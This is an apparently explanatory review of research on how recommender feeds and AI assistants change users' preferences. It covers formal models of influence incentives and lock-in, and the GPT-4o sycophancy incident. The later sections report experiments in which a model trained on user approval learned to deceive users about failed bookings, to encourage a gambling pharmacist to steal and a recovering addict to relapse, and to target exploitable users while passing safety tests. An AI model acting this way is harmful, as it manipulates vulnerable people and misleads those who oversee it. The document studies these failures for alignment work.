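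Other researchers had people stop using the platform altogether. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated it reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than a control group, knew less about the news and were less polarised on political issues. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election that also found higher well-being and less knowledge of the news. Pooling the deactivation studies gives a gain in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' updates and the advertising, so these studies can't isolate the recommender's effect.

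During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed some users' feeds. One team showed posts newest first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people then spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Another team, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from opposing sources and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures, including polarisation and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Seeing more from opposing sources did not harden their views, whereas it would have in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

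An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find that the feed algorithm shifted users' political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 5,000 active American users either the algorithmic feed or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023, and reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with.

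Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Graham, of the Queensland University of Technology, explains that the algorithm had led people to follow more right-leaning accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. This makes the Meta results less reassuring, because those experiments switched off the ranking for people already used to it and so could have missed changes it had made earlier.

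What a feed promotes also matters. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in X users' feeds, which shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Effects on YouTube appear weaker. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues showed nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos on a replica of the site and slanted the recommendations. Even strong slants had little effect on policy opinions, though the experiments were too short to rule out effects that build up slowly.

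Feeds can therefore change people, but the effect is usually small and sometimes too small to measure. None of these experiments tested whether a recommender changed people because doing so raised its score. X's algorithm might favour conservative posts merely because they attracted clicks in 2023, which would make the change in opinion a by-product.

### Choosing posts and writing replies

A recommender system can only show people content that already exists, whereas an assistant can write an argument for one user in seconds. For example, a feed can't show a restless accountant in Leeds a video about leaving her job to keep bees unless someone has filmed one. An assistant can make that case to her, fit it to her savings and answer her objections. It can also persuade her directly, whereas Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences spread on digital platforms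 less by direct persuasion than by patterns in what people see.

An assistant also has more information about the accountant, because she provides it directly. A feed has to infer from her clicks whether she enjoys or regrets watching poker videos. She can tell an assistant that she is trying to give up gambling, which could help it serve her better or reveal exactly where she is vulnerable. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people what they want can shape the answer. People rank the same options differently when they choose between them than when they put a price on each. So the accountant may form a preference while answering an assistant's question about whether she would rather have "security or freedom".

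Promotion in a feed is usually a separate item, such as a sponsored post, which a regulator can require the platform to label and a user can scroll past. In a chatbot's written answer, promotion can consist of a warmer adjective or the omission of a competitor. Nobody can remove it to recover a neutral answer, because there never was one. Some researchers have begun to study this by having people shop through either a search page or a chatbot. Companies can still keep promotion separate from the answer, as ChatGPT does when it shows sponsored placements.

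Conversations are also harder for outsiders to audit. A post exists independently of the feed's ranking, so others can find it, count how often it appears and move it up or down the feed, as researchers did in the experiment on partisan hostility. Feeds are hardly transparent, since the study of like-minded sources needed Meta's own data to describe what American users saw. But with an assistant, even the content is private. An auditor can send it thousands of test questions, but test accounts lack the months of memory that shape its replies to a real user. If an assistant steered anxious people towards one bank slightly more often than calm people, each person would see only their own answer, which would look reasonable.

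Finally, people scroll through a feed but ask an assistant questions, often because they intend to act on the answers. The Penn State experiment described by McVerry suggests why they may trust those answers. A chattier style made false health claims more credible and weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar, one of the researchers, adds that a reply to one's exact question seems tailored. However, the experiment compared chatbots with one another, so it does not show that people trust a chatbot more than a feed.

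It also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that checked the claim, some could choose whether to press one, and some had neither icon nor button. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Those who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, but that can't explain why trust also fell among those who had to.

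### Which arguments carry over

Kanwal and Tran treat YouTube recommendations and AI companions as examples of the same problem, because using either can change what a person wants. One could go further and describe an assistant as a recommender that selects replies instead of posts, from an unlimited catalogue.

The basic incentive carries over from recommenders to conversational systems. Krueger and colleagues noted that any system trained on human feedback could raise its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. How easily it can do so depends on the feedback. A recommender keeps collecting clicks from the people it has changed. In the standard method for training assistants, raters compare single replies, so a later change in a user cannot affect the score. If a company instead rewards return visits, or ratings from people who have used the assistant for months, changes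 in users can again affect the score, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram.

The argument that a system benefits from making its users more predictable is weaker for assistants than for recommenders. A recommender's job is to predict clicks, but an assistant that explains a tax form gains little from knowing what its user will do next. It may gain more from a user who is easily pleased, and such a user can still be hard to predict.

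The method of Carroll and colleagues would have to be rebuilt for conversational systems. It assumes that people pick from a list, whereas someone in a conversation can type anything. It also needs a neutral comparison, and conversation has no good equivalent of the random feed used for recommender systems. A random string of words would be useless, and a random choice among sensible replies would still carry the slant of the model that wrote them.

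Field results from recommender systems do not transfer to conversational systems either. An experiment that finds no effect from reordering other people's posts gives little reason to expect no effect from an assistant that argues with the user. Researchers also cannot repeat the same design, because an assistant has no equivalent of a newest-first feed to use as a baseline. They have to compare it with a differently trained assistant, a search engine or no help at all, and the size of the effect will depend on which they choose.

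## Whose preferences count when an AI can change them

A company that could measure every change in its users would still have to decide which version of each user its AI should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food, so the assistant has to choose between her earlier preferences and her present ones.

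The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence the preferences it ends up serving. Suppose its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

### A model in which the person can change

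Researchers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a plan for which action to take in every state. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, H, the number of steps that count.

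The reward function in this model never changes. That works for chess, where a win is worth the same throughout the game, but not for Alice, who rates the same burger differently in March and in June.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add a set of cognitive states, or views, that the person could hold. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, each view θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's view as well as the world. Below, R(t, θ) is the score that someone with view θ would give to what happens at step t.

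A view here means everything that affects the scores a person gives, including beliefs, moods and preferences. A user who marks an answer down after learning that it was false has changed her view, even if she wants the same things as before. The model does not distinguish belief change from preference change because methods that learn rewards from people's ratings cannot reliably separate them either.

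In this model, an AI influences a person if her views develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective (the total the AI tries to maximise) creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences her. This definition is wider than one that requires a causal path from the AI's action through the person to the reward, because it includes side effects. For example, if designers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random behaviour happened to change people, the objective would still create an influence incentive.

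A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every view the person could come to hold. Someone then has to decide which view counts.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original view or returns him to it. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system to show him conspiracy theories all the time. These are his scores.

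| Bob's view | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Changed | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. It loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because Bob still holds his original view when he sees it. From the second step on, his view has changed, and he gives the system 100 points each time.

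| Steps counted | Total for always showing conspiracy theories | Total for always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over H steps, influencing Bob yields 100H − 200 points and doing nothing yields 10H, so influence scores higher only when there are at least three steps. An appendix to the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the payoffs contradict that for horizons of one or two steps. The situation is also normatively ambiguous, because the original Bob would give ten steps of conspiracy theories −1,000 points and the changed Bob would give them +1,000.

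The original Bob and the changed Bob could keep adjusting their scores forever to outweigh each other. If the original Bob's first score were far lower than −100, as a defender of this objective might say it would be if he really minded, the changed Bob could raise his own scores in reply. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other.

Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which that assumption fails badly. A person gives the AI 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she scores both options higher, giving 25 points for being left alone and 20 for more influence. She prefers to be left alone both before and after the influence. Yet a system that maximizes total points will influence her at every step except the last. Over three steps, this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points, compared with 15 for always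 leaving her alone.

We can't tell from the scores alone which Bob is right. Suppose Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. If the tired Diana has the original Bob's scores and the Diana energised by exercise has the changed Bob's, the two problems are mathematically identical. Yet many people who would side with the original Bob would also side with the energised Diana, though others would call the nudge paternalistic. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't match both of those judgments.

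Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can convert any dynamic-reward process into an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward by including the whole history in the state. But the conversion works only after someone has chosen an objective, so it does not settle whose preferences count either.

### Holding people to their first view

Scoring every outcome by a person's initial preferences seems safer, because changing the person no longer changes the scores, but it can entrench those preferences. If Bob starts with his original view, such a system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to convert him again if he ever drifts back to his original view by himself. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months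 might not free him, because each time the system would be learning preferences that it had maintained.

A therapy chatbot could reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient endorses at the start of treatment. If designers base the chatbot's reward on the patient's views in the first week, it is rewarded for encouraging those patterns even when the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

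An AI can lock in a person's preferences without talking to her. In the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a robot make soup together. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who cares about the score but also enjoys particular jobs, and who comes to like a job more by doing it. At first, the only job she enjoys is delivering finished plates. If she dropped an onion in a pot on her way past, she would raise the score and begin to enjoy handling onions. A robot that judges outcomes by her initial tastes has an incentive to block her. A robot that instead adds up how well each moment suits her tastes at the time has an incentive to make her love onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy, and the robot gains by blocking the plates until she does.

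Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He never pursues this ambition on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life and score every step of it at −10. An assistant that scores by his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Ignoring changes in a person's preferences therefore does not remove the incentive to cause them, because she may be able to get what she first wanted only by becoming someone with different preferences.

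### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each giving a different answer to Alice's question. In the table, θ_0 is the person's view at the start, θ_t the view at step t and θ_H the view at the end. Σ means the expected sum over all steps. The column for Bob assumes a horizon of at least three steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
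|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t) | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θ_H) | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ_0) | Keeps him as it found him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ_chosen), where designers choose one view | Depends on the chosen view | Depends on the chosen view |
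| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(t, θ), averaged over the views he would be likely to hold at step t without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t), but only among policies that do not influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | No single total. Σ R(t, θ) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ, and no other policy that passes this test may be better for one θ and worse for none | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
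| Myopic reward | R(t, θ_t) for the current step only | Acts on his current view | Pushes him into poetry |

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that plan ahead to maximize clicks pursue a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Bob's example illustrates the danger of this objective.

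Final reward relies on hindsight, because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But the AI's influence may have shaped that later judgment. In Bob's case, final reward favours manipulation even over a single step, because the changed Bob gives it 100 points in hindsight, while the original Bob would have given inaction 10. Training on raters' choices between finished replies resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after reading all of it. A model can then earn more reward by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

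Privileged reward suits designers who are confident that one view is right, such as what the person would want if she were fully informed and calm. Nobody can put her in that state and ask, and correcting her actual answers for every bias requires a complete model of how people err. Even a well-chosen view can lead the system astray, as Derek's ambition does. Still, a narrow product may have an obvious view to privilege. An app for quitting smoking can reasonably prioritize the wish that led its users to install it.

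Three of the objectives compare the person's life with the AI to her life without it. Natural shifts reward allows for the changes people would go through anyway, so it is less likely to lock in their current preferences. The earlier test that scored recommenders by the preferences users would have developed with a random feed used the same idea. But natural shifts reward does not help people develop beyond what they would have managed alone, and it still ruins Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the AI. Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence and, within that limit, serves the person's preferences at each moment. In most of the examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

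ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) allows influence if every version of the person agrees that it is better than inaction. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor prefers their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce that judgement, and requires her agreement both before and after. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every view the person might reach. The drawback is that a single dissenting version of the person can veto any influence, so the AI can't nudge Diana off the sofa.

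The authors judge that constrained real-time reward never does anything clearly unacceptable in their five main examples. But doing nothing was a tolerable outcome in all five, which makes the result less reassuring. A patient who needs a chatbot to challenge her thinking would fare worse if it did nothing.

### How far ahead the system plans

Myopic reward counts only near-term results, in the hope that the system will then have no reason to change people for later gain. A shorter horizon does prevent some influence. A system can't learn a manipulation that takes ten steps if training counts only five, and it gains nothing from one that loses more reward at the start than it recovers within the horizon. With a horizon of two, the system does not try to change the original Bob.

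But a system with a short planning horizon also ignores the harm its influence does later. Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned, so she values later recommendations less. A system that plans one step ahead recommends clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead accounts for this loss and recommends ordinary news. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to addict its users, which takes more steps than a misleading headline.

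Neither shortening nor lengthening an AI system's planning horizon is always a safe way to prevent it from influencing people. In one constructed case, doing nothing scores 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then scores 9, 8, 7 and so on, and eventually starts to lose points again. Influence has the higher total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create an incentive to influence people.

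The paper's first theorem describes when long horizons are bound to create influence incentives under real-time reward. It covers finite cases with two possible views, no randomness, and no way back once the person has changed. Compare the average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run after changing her with the best long-run average it can earn without ever changing her. If

average after the change − best average without it > 0

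then every optimal policy will change her, provided the horizon is long enough. The reason is that getting her to change costs a limited amount, while the gain grows with every further step. If the change costs 1,000 points once and then brings in 2 extra points a step, it pays once more than 500 steps have followed. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same arithmetic is at work.

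The theorem doesn't show that the change is harmful, because a maths tutor whose pupils come to enjoy algebra, and then rate every lesson more highly, meets its conditions too. The theorem also doesn't show that a real system would find the optimal policy, or how many steps "long enough" is for real people.

How far ahead a system plans can also be hard to tell. Suppose a video service trains a model to predict how long a user's whole session will last after each possible recommendation, and always picks the video with the highest prediction. The system looks short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time. But the company retrains the model on the resulting sessions, so the new predictions include the effects of the system's later recommendations on users. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. Carroll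 and colleagues make this argument, but add that it applies less neatly to real services, whose estimates contain errors and whose users also change for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments, where a training method revealed rewards that the designers had meant to hide from the system.

Whether training a language model on raters' choices resembles final reward or myopic reward depends on what counts as a step. It resembles final reward if each word is a step, and myopic reward if each whole reply is. Neither description makes the training safe, because a model can flatter a rater within one reply.

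### Doing nothing as a baseline

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the idea of inaction is still useful in theory, and that designers should be especially careful wherever they can't define it.

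Conversation has no obvious neutral reply. Because a view includes beliefs, almost any informative answer counts as influence. This definition of influence sets no minimum size and does not distinguish teaching from misleading.

Inaction is not neutral either, because a gambler left alone may gamble more. An objective that lets his preferences develop as they would have without the AI protects him from the AI's influence but not from other people's.

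Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to fit the setting. For an educational system, they propose comparing a pupil's development with how the pupil would have developed with a human tutor. This is more practical because researchers can observe what tutors do. It also makes the choice of baseline an open judgement about what kind of influence is normal. Comparison with inaction can still show that an AI changes people, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

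### Acceptable influence without a correct formula

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a correct objective exists but are cautiously optimistic. People help friends through career changes and divorces without a theory of which self to serve, and the results are often acceptable. Societies also hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no voting rule satisfies every reasonable demand.

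The comparison with friends has limits, because training does something close to searching through thousands of ways to raise one number, and a friend doesn't. A small flaw in an assistant's objective therefore matters more, and it affects everyone who uses the assistant, while a friend's mistakes affect one person. On the other hand, the eight failures come from small invented cases with chosen payoffs, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. A company with a narrow product needs only an objective that works for that product. A general-purpose assistant can't rely on a narrow range of cases, because the same system may serve both Bob and Diana.

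As a compromise, Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a big decision should use a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant advance but point out that somebody must set the weights, and that a person who reset them at every decision could end up with plans that contradict each other. An AI may also have created one of the selves it is supposed to weigh, a problem Pettigrew's decision-maker faces to a lesser degree.

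*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumptions behind the question of whose preferences count: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with anyone's preferences. A good doctor, for example, doesn't decide whether to lie to a patient by working out which future version of the patient would be most pleased.

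### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran responded to the dynamic-reward model in January 2026. They accept that AI systems will change what people want, but object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose Constructive Alignment, in which an AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. Their model differs from the earlier one in three ways. It separates beliefs from preferences. It divides preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. It also distinguishes what the AI does from how designers present it, so a misleading menu counts as the designers' influence, not the algorithm's.

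They propose five limits:

1. Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a set level.
2. Reflective endorsement: looking back from the end, the person does not regret the course of events beyond a set level.
3. Bounded influence: at each step, the designers measure the distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. No single distance may exceed a maximum, and the sum of them may not exceed a budget.
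4. Epistemic integrity: the expected error in factual beliefs that shape her preferences does not grow.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would let the system convert Bob in the earlier example, because the changed Bob has no regrets. Final reward would allow it for the same reason. Epistemic integrity rules this out because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate. The first two limits protect Derek, whose misery as a poet conflicts with his ambition and ends in regret. Diana's trainer could probably go ahead, since a nudge to exercise deceives nobody and she is glad of it afterwards. Constructive Alignment can therefore treat Bob and Diana differently, which no formula based on their scores alone can do, by using more information, above all about whether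 the person's beliefs are true.

Slow changes of taste are harder for Kanwal and Tran's scheme to catch. Suppose Ammann's food assistant takes two years to narrow a man's tastes to burgers and fries. He believes nothing false, feels no conflict and regrets nothing. Only the influence budget and the concern for his options could rule this out, and Kanwal and Tran give no figure for the budget and no formula for the options. They also leave open how to measure the layers, distances and errors, and present the scheme as a sketch. Read literally, the limit on factual error is very strict, because it applies to each relevant belief separately. A conversation that corrected nine of a patient's misunderstandings but slightly worsened another would exceed it.

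Their most practical suggestion may be to impose more requirements on systems with more influence. A currency converter would face none of them, while a companion that remembers years of conversation might face them all.

### Following some changes and not others

Lock-in can also happen without any reward for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a record, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it at every step:

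new M = (1 − λ) · M + λ · V

When the assistant acts on this record, it pulls the user's values towards the record by α · (M − V). Suppose a woman's priorities move from 0 to 1 on some scale when she has a child. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the assistant pulls her back by 0.2 at the next step, while its record moves forward by only 0.1. The assistant holds her back because its record is out of date and it is persuasive, although nothing in the model rewards it for doing so.

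Tomašev and colleagues conclude that this kind of fixed pull can trap people in values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that more adaptive assistants may avoid this. They also describe a "trust trap" in the model, where people use an assistant more when its record matches their values. A user whose values the assistant has kept from changing therefore keeps trusting it, even as both the assistant and the user's values become less suited to current circumstances.

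Some of this follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, one set of values fits the environment best at any time and people do worse the further they are from it, so holding them back is bound to leave them somewhat worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change in society can be morally necessary. The strength of the pull is also assumed rather than measured. An assistant that adapts quickly has the opposite weakness, since it would follow Bob into his conspiracy theories within days.

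An assistant that should follow some changes in a person's preferences but not others has to distinguish between them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this problem using people's judgements about who should receive a kidney, some of which shifted over time. If a person's later answers reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should follow them. If she has not yet formed a stable view, the AI should present more cases and wait. If she did not deliberate over all the information, the AI should arguably ignore the shift. Her answers may look the same in all three situations, so developers would need to know why she changed her mind.

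## Influence learned from users' approval

A developer who trains a model to please its users can end up with one that manipulates them. Users rate a reply by how it looks at that moment, and a comforting lie can look better than the truth. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how manipulative this kind of training could make a model.

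### Four settings and a simulated thumbs-up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both, and collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs buttons, which don't produce pairs of replies to compare.

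The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations in four settings. At first, every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that the user could give a harmful reply a good rating.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble, steal or take drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the risks |
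| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed, which the user could not see | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky action | Getting the user to try it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To omit the drawbacks, so that far more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

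Before this training, the model showed almost no harmful behaviour apart from some of the risky advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

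Only some of these behaviours change what a person believes or wants. The pharmacist already wanted to gamble, and the model got its rating by supporting her. In the advice setting, users were undecided, and the model scored higher by persuading them to take the risky action, so it had an influence incentive in the full sense. Williams and colleagues call all these behaviours "feedback gaming". They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user.

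The training conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with the shorter ones. So a model doesn't need to plan far ahead to learn manipulation.

### Singling out the users who reward it

Most people in therapy would presumably give a low rating to a chatbot that told them to steal, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of exploitable and other users. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the exploitable users, even when they made up just 2% of the total, while behaving properly with everyone else.

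An invented example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 98% of users rate an honest reply 0.8 and a validating reply 0.2, while the other 2% rate the honest reply 0.2 and the validating reply 0.9.

| What the model does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Validates everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Validates only the 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

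The last average is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9. It is only 0.014 higher than the average for honesty, so a company watching its overall approval rate might not notice the difference. But training works on individual conversations, and in a conversation with an exploitable user, validation scores 0.9 and honesty scores 0.2.

The model also has to recognise these users. In the example, validating an exploitable user gains 0.7, and validating an ordinary user loses 0.6. Validation therefore has a positive expected gain only if the chance that the user is exploitable is above 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. Because only 2% of users are exploitable, a clue must be at least 42 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level.

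The experiment gave the model such clues in notes on each user, which described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In one follow-up test, the researchers replaced these descriptions with an arbitrary trait, the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red were exploitable and users who liked blue were not, and did so faster than with the original notes. In another test, the researchers removed the notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out during the conversation who was exploitable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

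Half the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, which made the task much easier than finding 2% of users from faint hints. But a real assistant may have months of remembered conversations to draw on.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. One user was a restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, who was worried about staying awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy" and told him to take a small hit. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it planned to warn him about relapse. Most of the harmful reasoning justified the reply as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, since the researchers' instructions repeatedly prompted the model to state its motives, and a model's written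 reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

### Safety training, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model being trained learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtler steering.

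The booking setting shows how a filter can backfire. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the error counted as deception, but it still let these replies through. Travellers talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking system was down, whereas they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

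The switch from lying to dissuasion came from a separate round of training, so it shows what behavior training produces when one strategy is blocked. It provides little evidence about whether the model plans during a conversation, although it looks like the kind of adaptation that Carroll and colleagues would count as a sign of intent.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that come with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In another, it gives feedback on a poem or an argument that the user claims to like. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on these tests and on a test of toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users had been exploitable, the difference disappeared, since the quiz questions did not resemble conversations with a gullible patient. Adding safety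 examples improved the models' test scores but left their behaviour in therapy conversations largely unchanged, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's replies to the kinds of messages used in its training. Only the developer can do that, and a judge model may still miss subtle cases.

### Simulated users and small models

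One objection is that no real person gave a rating. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions led to good experiences, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but the argument relies heavily on the 2% experiment, where the clues were unusually clear.

In a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, real people rated a model's answers, and training on those ratings made the model better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. Those raters were judging answers for someone else, and a model usually knows nothing about such raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their approval could learn to fit its tricks to each user.

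Llama-3-8B is also tiny and old by 2026 standards. The researchers found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but those are old too. A more capable model might be better at recognising harm and refusing to take part, or better at spotting who can be exploited. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

### The GPT-4o update

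In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model, released over 24 and 25 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

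The thumbs ratings were one of several changes, including others involving memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI describes no test in its account that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

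Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

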